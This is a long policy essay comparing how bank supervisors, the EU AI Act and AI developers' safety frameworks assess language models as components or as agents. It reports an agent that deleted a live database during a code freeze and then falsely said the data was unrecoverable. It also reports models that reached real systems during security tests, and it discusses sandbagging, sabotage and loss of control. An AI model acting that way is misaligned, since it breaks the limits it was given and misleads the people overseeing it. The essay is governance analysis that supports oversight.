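Sorting an agent's failures into existing categories makes it harder to see that they have the same cause. Suppose a bank uses one language model for refunds, fraud alerts and loan correspondence. The three managers responsible each report that a fault could cost up to $3 million, which is below the $5 million threshold for informing the board. Then the supplier releases a faulty update, all three systems fail on the same day, and the bank loses $9 million even though every manager followed the rules.

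SR 26-2 addresses this problem for the models it covers. The Federal Reserve and its partners consider it sound practice to assess model risk in aggregate as well as model by model, because several models may rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. But the guidance excludes generative AI, even though a general-purpose language model is probably more likely to be used in several departments than a model built to price mortgages. The OCC's framework does apply to generative AI, but it says explicitly that it doesn't imply any requirement to aggregate AI risk.

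The OCC could answer that its framework already covers connections between risks. It may help examiners identify how AI risk passes from one category to another, and banks' internal reports may include concentrations, such as heavy reliance on one supplier. A bank that did this well would notice the shared model without a separate AI category, but only if someone chose to look. A list of which systems use which model would be an easy safeguard, and a bank can keep one however it classifies the risk.

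### Does a rules-based agent fall between the two bank documents?

The OCC gives an example of a rules-based agent, but SR 26-2 excludes deterministic rules and the OCC's framework is about AI, so some systems may be covered by neither. To test this, suppose a bank builds three versions of System D to handle disputed card charges. In each version, fixed code pays up to $200 when the label is "refund", and only the part that produces the label changes.

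| What produces the label | SR 26-2 | OCC framework |
|---|---|---|
| A statistical classifier that estimates the chance that a claim is genuine | Covers it, if the method is complex enough and the system isn't agentic | Covers it, but the OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic AI |
| A large language model | Out of scope, as generative AI | Covers it |
| A rule that looks for the words "arrived broken" | Excludes it, as a deterministic rule with no theory behind it | Unclear |

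SR 26-2 fairly clearly excludes the keyword rule from its scope. Calling the system an agent wouldn't bring it into scope, because SR 26-2 also excludes agentic AI.

The OCC's framework can be read as either including or excluding simple rules-based agents. Its definition of super intelligence builds on an existing federal definition of artificial intelligence, which first describes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A keyword rule arguably does that. But the definition also describes systems that use automated analysis to turn what they perceive into models and then draw inferences from those models, which a rule that searches for two words does not do. On the other hand, the OCC's own example of a system that could be riskier than a sophisticated one is a simple rules-based agent, which would be an odd choice if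 the framework excluded such agents.

The OCC probably means to include rules-based agents, at least when they can start transactions, but a bank's lawyer could cite the definition to argue the opposite. If that argument succeeded, neither document would cover the simplest version of System D, even though it pays the same refunds as the other versions.

In the statistical version, the classifier alone is an ordinary model under SR 26-2. But if the bank counts the classifier and the payment code together as an agentic system, the combination may fall outside that guidance and its relatively detailed advice on validation. So the choice between assessing the model and the system matters even to supervisors who reject a separate category. A careful bank would validate the classifier as a model and then check the payment code as part of the larger system, since neither document prevents it from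 doing both.

A gap between these documents doesn't create a legal loophole, because neither sets enforceable standards. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for not following SR 26-2, but they may act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management. The OCC's framework is looser still, since it is a resource for examiners. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Ordinary operational risk management applies to the keyword rule in any case.

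The gap matters more for what an examiner sees. An examiner who asks for the bank's list of models won't find the keyword rule on it. The rule may also be missing from the list of AI systems, because the team that wrote it years ago never thought of it as AI. It would be better to ask for a list of everything that can start a payment without a person's approval, which would include all three versions of System D as well as System E.

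## Catastrophic risk: assessing the model, the system or the agent

The refund desks can at worst put the shop out of business. Other frameworks deal with much graver harms, such as an engineered disease, an attack on a power grid, or an AI system that people can no longer stop. Most of these frameworks place duties on the company that trains the model. That company usually tests the model before anyone has built a refund desk on it, so it has to judge a component without knowing which systems will contain it. Whether such testing is enough depends on what the model would contribute to the catastrophe.

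### Two routes to catastrophe

One route to catastrophe is dangerous knowledge, as when a model explains how to make a weapon and a person then makes it. The model needs no tools, memory or plan, because the person does everything except the explaining. If the shop put an open chat box on its website, the model behind it could do this kind of harm without being an agent. The main protections are getting the model to refuse, filtering its answers and checking who is asking.

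The other route is dangerous action, where the system carries out the harmful steps itself. An agent attacking a network looks for a weakness, tries to exploit it, reads the result and tries something else. Loss of control also requires a system that keeps acting, for instance by copying itself to another computer or hiding what it has done. A model that returns one answer to a careful reader and then stops can't do any of this. Protections against dangerous action include narrow permissions, monitoring and a working off-switch.

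A single field can involve both routes. In cybersecurity, a model can write attack code for a person to run, or an agent can carry out the whole attack. Biology is also less clear-cut than it looks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risk, has one threshold for models that significantly help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit to develop new ones. People would still do the physical work in both cases, but the higher threshold concerns help over a long project, where a model with tools may be much more useful than one that can only chat.

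Anthropic's biology evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), shows how hard it is to separate the model's knowledge from its tools. Of 32 participants across two scenarios, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Teams also reported significant problems that came from the product and its tools, not necessarily from the model. The evaluation therefore measured the model in a particular harness, and better software might have produced higher scores.

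### The older debate about tools and agents

If dangerous action needs an agent, developers could avoid that route by not building agents. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a version of this argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), while assessing a research group that worked on AI risk. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. The argument has three main premises:

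1. Software can calculate the best action without carrying it out.
2. A person can look at the result, ask about alternatives and decide whether to act.
3. Most software already works this way, so developers will probably build very capable AI as a tool before they build it as an agent.

Karnofsky concluded that people worried about AI were paying too little attention to a much safer design, which could also help them work out whether an agent would be safe.

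The first premise has held up well. System A is a tool in this sense, and even in System E the model only requests payments. The third was right for a while, since chatbots reached the public before agents did, but within a few years companies connected the same models to tools. The second premise is the weakest, since the experiments on human review suggest that people often approve what they should have stopped. A tool's safety depends on the person who reads its advice, and that person offers no protection if they want the weapon themselves.

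Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on technology, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would become agents. The essay's first premise is that a person who approves every step is slow and expensive, so a company that removes the person will outcompete one that doesn't. The second is that a system that can choose actions can also choose what to look up, what to calculate and which examples to learn from, which makes it better at the task itself. If both are true, a developer who starts with a tool will be under constant pressure to turn it into an agent.

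Both premises look strong now. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, advertises a model that can work on engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are agents that a lead agent assigns to parts of a task. Nobody could approve each of their steps. GPT-3.5 coded better when run in a loop, which supports the technical premise. But the pressure to build agents is uneven. A shop gains little from automating the ten refund requests a year that might end in court, and many applications still need only one model call. Gwern's argument implies only that someone will build an agent from any capable model.

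In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the common assumption that advanced AI would be a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own long-term goals. He argued that people want particular tasks done, each with a limited scope, budget and deadline. AI research also consists of such tasks, so automating it could speed up progress without any system rewriting itself. A large collection of bounded services could then together have superhuman ability in almost everything, with none of them acting as a general-purpose agent in the world.

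Drexler's predictions have partly come true since 2019. Most agents work on bounded tasks, and AI is speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI has made research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. But Drexler expected many specialised systems, whereas companies now use one general model for coding, customer service and biology, so a flaw in that model can appear in all of these services at once. The bounds on tasks have also become very loose. A task that runs for days with a thousand subagents may have a scope and a deadline, but a reviewer would learn more from asking which accounts the agents can use.

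This debate matters for risk frameworks because it affects what developers should test. If AI models had remained tools in Karnofsky's sense, a developer could have tested a model by reading its answers. Since others will run the model in an agent loop, the developer also has to test what it can do in one.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products.

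For systems, the rules depend mainly on intended purpose. The Act bans a few uses and classes others as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure, regardless of who or what chooses the steps. System E chooses its own steps and pays out money, but it isn't high-risk because refunding kettles isn't on the list. A model that only ranks job applicants for a recruiter normally is high-risk.

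The Act's strictest rules for models depend on capability. They cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through products built on a model. Developers of these models have to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which would take about 12 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second.

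A threshold based on training compute is easy to check, and it covers large models before anyone has given them tools, which is the right time to assess dangerous knowledge. But a model's training compute doesn't change when someone connects it to a payment account or a power station. The threshold can also miss a smaller model that a very good harness makes as capable as a larger one. The Act partly addresses these gaps by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on criteria that include the model's autonomy and access to tools.

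The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. It is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its chapter on safety and security specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers who follow the Code have to test models with scaffolding and tools that match both the expected use and what a malicious user could realistically put together. They also have to update their report on a model if they have reason to think its safety case no longer holds. The Code's examples include access to additional tools and a material change in how people integrate the model into systems.

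This comes close to treating a new agent as a reason for a new assessment, but the duty falls on the model's developer. If the shop adds a payment tool to System B, the developer may never find out. That hardly matters for one shop, but it would matter if ten thousand companies gave the same model access to their production servers in the same month. Each company would be making only a small change, and the developer would see only an increase in traffic.

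In *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Risk Management Framework*, Fina argues that the EU AI Act isn't adequate for agents. Fina's most specific objection is that the risk management Article 9 requires for high-risk systems assumes a defined purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses and a manageable range of harms, and that a general-purpose agent that does whatever its user asks has none of these.

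The objection is convincing for an office assistant with a browser, a mailbox and a code interpreter, but weaker for System E, which has one purpose and three tools. Fina also underrates the rules for models, because the designation criteria and the Code address autonomy and tools directly, even though neither uses "agent" as a legal category.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk AI now follow different timetables. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.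 The Commission can therefore already question a developer about loss of control, but a company that lets an agent reject job applicants doesn't have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements until December 2027.

### What the AI companies assess

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have frontier safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with such a framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these frameworks provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

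Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automated research mostly concern what a model can do, whereas its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings depends largely on how the model is deployed. That threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge. The same model could fall below the threshold when handling refunds and above it inside Anthropic, where it might be able to influence how the company trains later models.

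The policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. The policy doesn't explicitly require a new analysis when a model gets new tools, memory or permissions. If Anthropic let a model it had already analysed edit the code that trains the next one, the model could do more damage without being any more capable. The rule about riskier internal models might apply, though it compares a model with other models, not with the same model under earlier permissions. If it didn't apply, Anthropic could leave the change until the next Risk Report.

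The 2024 version required a full assessment once a model's effective computing power had grown enough, or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic admitted that year that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. It judged the resulting risk to be low, but a developer can underestimate a model's abilities by testing it in a poor set-up.

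OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to naming agents as something to assess. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It covers new frontier models and any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use. It also covers a major change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if the change means the earlier assessment no longer applies. The tests should use the best available scaffolding and a version that rarely refuses, to approximate what a capable adversary could get out of the model.

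In May 2026, OpenAI added a document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for the same four risks as the EU's Code. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further protections. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, reports that the framework now merges misalignment with machine learning research. This makes sense because an AI that does AI research has unusual opportunities for sabotage. The analysis also criticises the framework for still depending on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. The same is true of most of the triggers in the table.

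| | What the developer assesses | Tools and harness in the tests | What prompts another assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models, with one threshold that also depends on reliance and access | No fixed set-up | Three to six months passing, a much more capable public model, or a riskier internal one |
| OpenAI | Models, and agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier | The best available scaffolding | An unexpected jump in capability, or a major change in deployment |
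| Google DeepMind, 2025 versions | Models | Scaffolding like that of the systems people will probably build | Meaningful new capabilities, or a material gain in performance |
| EU Code of Practice | Models with systemic risk | Scaffolding and tools that match expected use and realistic misuse | A material change in capabilities, tools or integration, and six months passing for the most capable models |

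Suppose a company releases a model in March as a chat assistant, connects it to users' mailboxes in May, gives it persistent notes in July and lets users turn off approvals in September. The mailbox connection is a new tool, so it fits the Code's example directly, and OpenAI's rule would cover it if the change were major enough. Persistent notes and approval settings would have to fall under one of the broader headings. A rule that covers only performance improvements might not apply to turning off approvals at all, because that doesn't make the agent better at its work.

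### One model released in two forms

In its latest release, Anthropic varies a model's safeguards by deployment. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable is available to anyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those fields.

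When Fable's filters flag a request, the safeguards pass it to a different model. Most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity questions to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. When Anthropic introduced the first pair in June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes flag harmless requests. Anthropic also keeps Fable data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

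Fable and Mythos can do the same things without the filters, so a framework that assessed only the trained network would have to give them the same rating. Their risks differ because of who can use them and what happens to a flagged request. The two releases are good evidence that developers can base decisions on the system and still test the model.

Anthropic divides access to Fable and Mythos by subject and by user, not by whether the model serves as a component or an agent. A company can use Fable to draft one email or to run a thousand subagents for a week, and the filters for biology and cybersecurity apply in both cases. A security researcher with access to Mythos might only ask it questions in a chat window. This approach suits the risks from dangerous knowledge and misused hacking skills, but it does much less about an agent that an honest customer has given too many permissions.

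The filters can also complicate the customer's own tests. If the shop sells garden chemicals as well as kettles, a complaint about a leaking bottle of pesticide might set off a safeguard. With the fallback switched on, a different model would handle part of the case, so the shop should include some of these complaints in its tests of System E. Developers who call Fable directly have to configure the fallback themselves, and the inventory entry should list this setting alongside the harness version.

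### Whether testing the model is enough

Fina argues that most existing frameworks assess what a model can do, while the harm from agents usually comes from how they behave over many steps. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, gives five reasons to think that agents have a different kind of risk. Errors can compound over a sequence of steps. Tools give an agent more ways to cause harm and give attackers more ways to reach it. People check an agent only now and then, so it can go wrong for a long time unnoticed. Groups of agents can behave in ways that nobody could predict from testing each one on its own. And agents meet situations that their designers didn't anticipate.

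A risk that is small at each step can become large over a long run. Suppose a model takes a seriously harmful step once in 100,000 steps. A developer who tests 10,000 separate steps has about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful ones. A customer then runs 1,000 subagents for 500 steps each, or 500,000 steps in all. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful step is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^500,000, or more than 99%. Real failures cluster, because a model tends to go wrong in the same circumstances each time. The long run could therefore be safer than the calculation suggests, or much worse if it happens to create those circumstances.

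Fina proposes the AI Agent Risk Management Framework (AARMF). It rates each risk on the four dimensions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use for whole systems, but replaces goal complexity with "goal directedness". A developer documents the agent and its intended use, then identifies, rates and reduces the risks, revises the ratings when the agent or its deployment changes, and decides who has authority over the agent. The companies' frameworks mostly lack the revision step, which has the developer reassess the risks when the deployment changes, even if the model stays the same.

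The worked example rates the risk that users become emotionally attached to agents that simulate human companions. The average rating starts high and drops to medium after measures such as reminders that the agent is a computer program and limits on how deep the relationship can become. Both ratings are an assessor's judgements, and the example provides no evidence that the measures work. Averaging is a poor choice for catastrophic risk. If each of the four dimensions ran from 1 to 5, a narrow, supervised agent that controlled a dam might get 5 for efficacy and 1 for everything else, for an average of 2. A companion agent that scored 3 on every dimension would rank above it. The TrustX framework avoids this problem by letting one top score decide the tier.

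Defenders of model assessment can reply that a model's dangerous abilities are present in every system that contains it. Thousands of organisations build on a single developer's model. Hardly any of them could test whether it helps with weapons, and it would be dangerous if they all tried. If someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), they can run it without the developer's filters, monitoring or access rules. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that Google has raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover threats from insiders and well-resourced groups, which protects the model whatever systems people build on it.

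For dangerous knowledge, this reply seems right. Fina's claim that an agent's harm rarely comes from a single output is true of refund agents, but one correct answer to the wrong person could contribute to a catastrophe. The reply does overstate how fully a model's abilities carry over into the systems built on it. The model in System D may contain a great deal of chemical knowledge, but the harness only lets it return one of four labels. Each answer therefore conveys at most two bits of information, which is no use to someone who wants a recipe.

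Testing a model for dangerous actions gives stronger evidence when the model fails than when it succeeds. If a model fails at an attack with the best tools and harness available, an agent with the same model and worse tools will probably fail too, so one good test can reassure thousands of customers. But if the model succeeds, the developer still doesn't know whether a particular agent will ever attempt the attack or have the access it needs. Mitchell and colleagues draw a related distinction between risks inherent in the base model, which are present at every level of autonomy, and risks that autonomy amplifies. Inaccuracy is both kinds of risk, and a test of the model can measure how often it gets facts wrong but not what an agent will do with a wrong fact hundreds of steps into a task.

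A failed attack can also stop being reassuring. Someone may build a better harness after the test, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Most importantly, fewer models now fail. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. In November, the company decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the current threshold. Mowshowitz disputed the decision, partly because of METR's 1.9 figure. That figure doesn't settle the matter, since the criterion in Anthropic's policy is whether progress in AI capabilities has doubled, and faster research may not produce proportionally faster progress. But a model that is arguably just below a threshold is much less reassuring than one that plainly can't do the task.

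While sabotage by a misaligned system is only just plausible, Anthropic's recommendations for the industry let a developer rely mostly on showing that its models aren't capable enough to carry it out. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need a mix of restricted access, code review, monitoring of what its AI systems do internally, and evidence that the models don't tend to deceive or sabotage. It can gather some of the evidence about deception by testing the model before release. For the rest, it has to know which agents are running, what they can reach and what they have been doing.

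## Whether the distinction holds in real deployments

Before a company can track its agents, someone has to decide which of its systems are agents. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agent products, had to make this decision for software that people were already buying.

### What counts as an agent in the AI Agent Index

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the latest edition, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 products as they stood on December 31, 2025. They required each product to meet all four criteria they drew from earlier work, rather than choosing among existing definitions of an agent or adding their own. The entries for System E are inferences.

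| Criterion | What a product needs | System E |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | At least level 2 on Feng's scale, where user and agent plan and work together | Meets it |
| Goal complexity | Can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, given only a high-level task | Meets it |
| Environmental interaction | Can choose its tools and has write access to a computer | Meets it, if access to a payment account is enough |
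| Generality | Can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks | Probably fails, since it only handles refunds |

System E would also be left out of the index, which only covers general-purpose products that the public can use with little set-up. That restriction makes sense for a catalogue of influential products, but if the shop used the four criteria for its own risk policy, it might conclude that a system that chooses its own steps and pays out money isn't an agent.

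The researchers used language models to find 95 candidates and selected 30. Some of the other 65 may still have been agents, because a product also needed some sign of impact to be included, such as a developer worth at least $1 billion. Of the 30, 12 are chat applications with tools, 5 mainly operate a browser or computer, and 13 are platforms that businesses use to build agents for their own workflows. Even with written criteria, the researchers had to document ambiguous cases in full before deciding whether to include them.

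Many of these products operate at more than one level of autonomy. In the same chat window, ChatGPT Agent can answer a question (level 1) or act on websites and ask for approval only at sensitive steps (level 4). The AI Agent Index website puts business platforms at levels 1 to 2 while someone is designing an agent and at levels 3 to 5 once the agent is running. A purchasing team that watches a demonstration of the design screen will therefore see a person making most of the decisions, but the same product may later start work whenever an email arrives, with nobody watching. A company that buys such a product has to classify each agent its staff build, instead of classifying the product once at purchase.

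### What developers disclose about safety

Staufer and colleagues tried to fill in 45 fields of information for each product, eight of them about safety. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety fields, or 56%. The share was highest for business platforms (66%) and lowest for chat applications (44%). Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields.

Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products. Only four products had a system card (a developer's report on safety tests) for the agent rather than just the model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

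An empty field means only that the researchers found no public information. The company may still have tested its product, and some vendors may show test results to customers privately. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The researchers ran no tests themselves, so the index can't show whether products with empty fields are more dangerous.

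The gaps still matter to buyers. Nearly all the products run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish long safety reports. A shop that buys a refund agent built on one of these models could easily mistake the model's report for a report on the agent. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model can give false assurance. They describe an agent built on HubSpot's Breeze platform as a joint product, because HubSpot can't anticipate every use and the customer can't inspect the underlying model. It's possible that neither HubSpot nor the customer has tested the finished agent.

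### How people supervise agents in practice

The index documents what products allow, not how people use them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* has some data on use from two sources. The first is a sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through Anthropic's programming interface. It covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could only examine each call in isolation. The second is Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, but this is a single product that people mostly use for programming. To protect privacy, Claude classified the data and staff didn't read it.

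Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted, and called each stretch a turn.

| Measure | Starting point | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user automatically approves every action | About 20%, for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, for users with around 10 sessions | About 9%, for more experienced users |
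| Length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes, in late September 2025 | Over 45 minutes, in early January 2026 |

The last row compares dates, not levels of experience, and covers unusually long turns; the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns grew smoothly, with no jump when new models came out, and had become somewhat shorter again by mid-February. Anthropic concludes that better models don't fully explain the increase, and that users probably also came to trust the product and gave it more ambitious work.

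Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect measure of oversight. About 32% of them supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

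The users with 750 sessions may also have been unusual from the start. Anthropic's figures on automatic approval, published on February 18, cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more in their first week too. If so, the rise from 20% to 40% probably overstates how much a typical user changes.

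In the wider sample of tool calls, about 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. The 73% figure may be too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, or too low, because Anthropic can't see reviews that happen later in a customer's own software. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, so a framework that exempts supervised systems would depend on supervision that becomes less common as tasks get more complex.

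Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls and customer service for only a few percent. Programmers can often find an agent's mistakes by running the code, but a clerk can't find out whether the kettle was cracked by issuing the refund. The study is therefore better evidence about coding agents than about System E.

Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that about 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that users now average 20 hours a week with the product. The sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it is better suited to comparing people than to tracking how one person's habits change. The approval figures from February may already be out of date, because Claude Code's automated reviewer has since become the default.

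### Four ways a classification goes out of date

Suppose the shop classifies all five refund desks correctly in March. The classifications could still be wrong by the autumn.

#### A setting or connector adds tools

Of the 30 products in the index, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect tools to a model. An employee can use it to give an assistant a new ability without asking a programmer. System A may become much like System E if someone connects it to the shop's payment service, though its name and inventory entry would stay the same. Switching on a memory feature would make it more like System C.

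The best-documented case is in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. The tests seemed safe because of this supposed isolation, but a misconfigured network setting had connected Claude to the open internet.

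Anthropic then had trouble finding out which runs the mistake affected. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents, but that search missed some runs with internet access. It found the fourth incident in August while preparing transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

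Checking the setting before each run would take much less work. A few lines of code could try to contact an outside server and stop the test if the server responded. The shop could also compare each system's current tools and permissions with its inventory entry every night, and suspend any system that no longer matched.

#### Users stop checking

The clearest evidence on whether the distinction holds is the rise in automatic approval among experienced users of Claude Code, although the increase in interruptions shows that many of them hadn't stopped supervising altogether. Experiments on human approval suggest that even people who still approve each action may miss a lot.

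A platform's defaults can also hide the change. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically, for example when data changes, can run in the background without approval. Someone who checks only the default setting could record that a person approves every action, even if most of the work happens in the automatic runs.

If a classification depends on a person checking the system's output, the shop should record how often that person changes it. Suppose clerks edited 30% of System A's drafts in March and 4% in September. The drafts may have improved, or the clerks may have stopped reading them. The shop can't tell which from the edit rate alone, but the drop would be a good reason to measure the clerks' catch rate again.

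#### One system's agent becomes another's tool

An agent can call another agent much as it calls a search tool. Each agent may have passed a review by its own owner without anyone having reviewed the two together.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts such arrangements into three tiers according to the minimum amount of shared governance that the interacting agents can rely on. The examples below apply the tiers to System E.

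| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example with System E | What the shop can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | System E asks the shop's own stock agent whether a kettle is available | Change or stop either agent |
| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment | System E negotiates with a delivery company's agent on a marketplace | Change its own agent, and ask the marketplace to enforce the rules |
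| Open environments | No central authority | A customer's personal agent emails System E | Change its own agent, or refuse to deal with the other one |

The controls available to the shop depend on the tier. If System E and the stock agent keep passing a case back and forth, the shop can read both logs and repair whichever agent is at fault. If the other agent belongs to a delivery company, the shop may need a contract to access the relevant logs. If a customer's agent invents a photo of a cracked kettle, the shop may not even know that an agent sent it. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations identify a system's tier before deciding whether to deploy it, and recognise which problems they can't fix alone.

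A system can move into the open tier without any action by its owner. System E takes email from the public, so it enters an open environment as soon as a customer's agent emails it. The shop might review every software release and still miss this change.

These tiers supplement the line between components and agents. Reid and colleagues count a language-model system as an agent only if it plans, acts and observes in a loop, which excludes System D. But a customer's agent could send System D twenty versions of a false claim until System D labels one "refund". This exchange involves only one agent, so it falls outside their analysis, which covers two or more, even though the shop loses the money.

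The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* has a simpler rule that gives a group of agents the highest tier of any agent in it. This stops a company from hiding a dangerous agent among harmless ones, but can underrate a combination. Suppose one agent sets kettle prices according to stock levels, while another orders stock according to prices. Each might score 2 out of 3 for temporal coupling, since its actions feed into a longer workflow. Once connected, they form a continuous feedback loop, which scores 3. The group should then be in the top tier even though neither agent was. A new assessment of the pair would find this. The framework calls for one when tools or context change, but somebody has to notice that the two agents are now connected.

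There is less evidence of this failure than of the other three. Six of the 30 products in the index support a protocol for communication between agents, and all six are business platforms. That shows such connections are possible, but not how often people use them. It is hard to find a public account of a real loss caused by one company's agent using another's as a tool.

#### Vendors choose the word

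Calling a product an "agent" can help a vendor sell it, but can also lead to a longer security review or get the product blocked from websites.

Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action over Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, because it didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has argued that AI assistants work "just like a human assistant" when they fetch material for a user, so websites' rules for automated crawlers shouldn't apply to them. The index lists Comet at levels 4 to 5, with no documented way for the user to step in during a task. Perplexity may be right that Comet serves its user's interests, but that doesn't help a website judge what Comet might do unsupervised.

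Websites may also struggle to recognise products other than Comet. Six of the 30 products identify themselves to websites in much the same way as an ordinary Chrome browser. For 21 products, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI.

It is harder to measure how many vendors use the word too freely. One online directory lists more than 600 "agentic" products, but the gap between that figure and the 30 in the index doesn't measure overuse, because the index left out many real agents that were too specialised or obscure. In a 2025 McKinsey survey that Staufer and colleagues cite, 62% of companies said they were at least experimenting with agents, but the result depends partly on what each company calls an agent.

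A product's name can also become outdated. ChatGPT and Perplexity started in 2022 and later gained the ability to act for users. A buyer should ask the vendor who or what chooses the next step, which tools the system can use, and what it can do in its least supervised setting.

### Replit's coding agent and the deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software company founders called SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about the project as he went. The user describes the application, and the agent writes the code, runs it and changes the database.

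After more than a week, Lemkin declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. But the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked. It also wrote, falsely, that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin restored the data with Replit's rollback feature.

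The agent's account of panicking is poor evidence of what went wrong. A model asked to explain a deletion will produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it describes what led to the command. Lemkin's failed code freeze is more informative. The freeze was only text that the model read, and it did not change the agent's access to the database.

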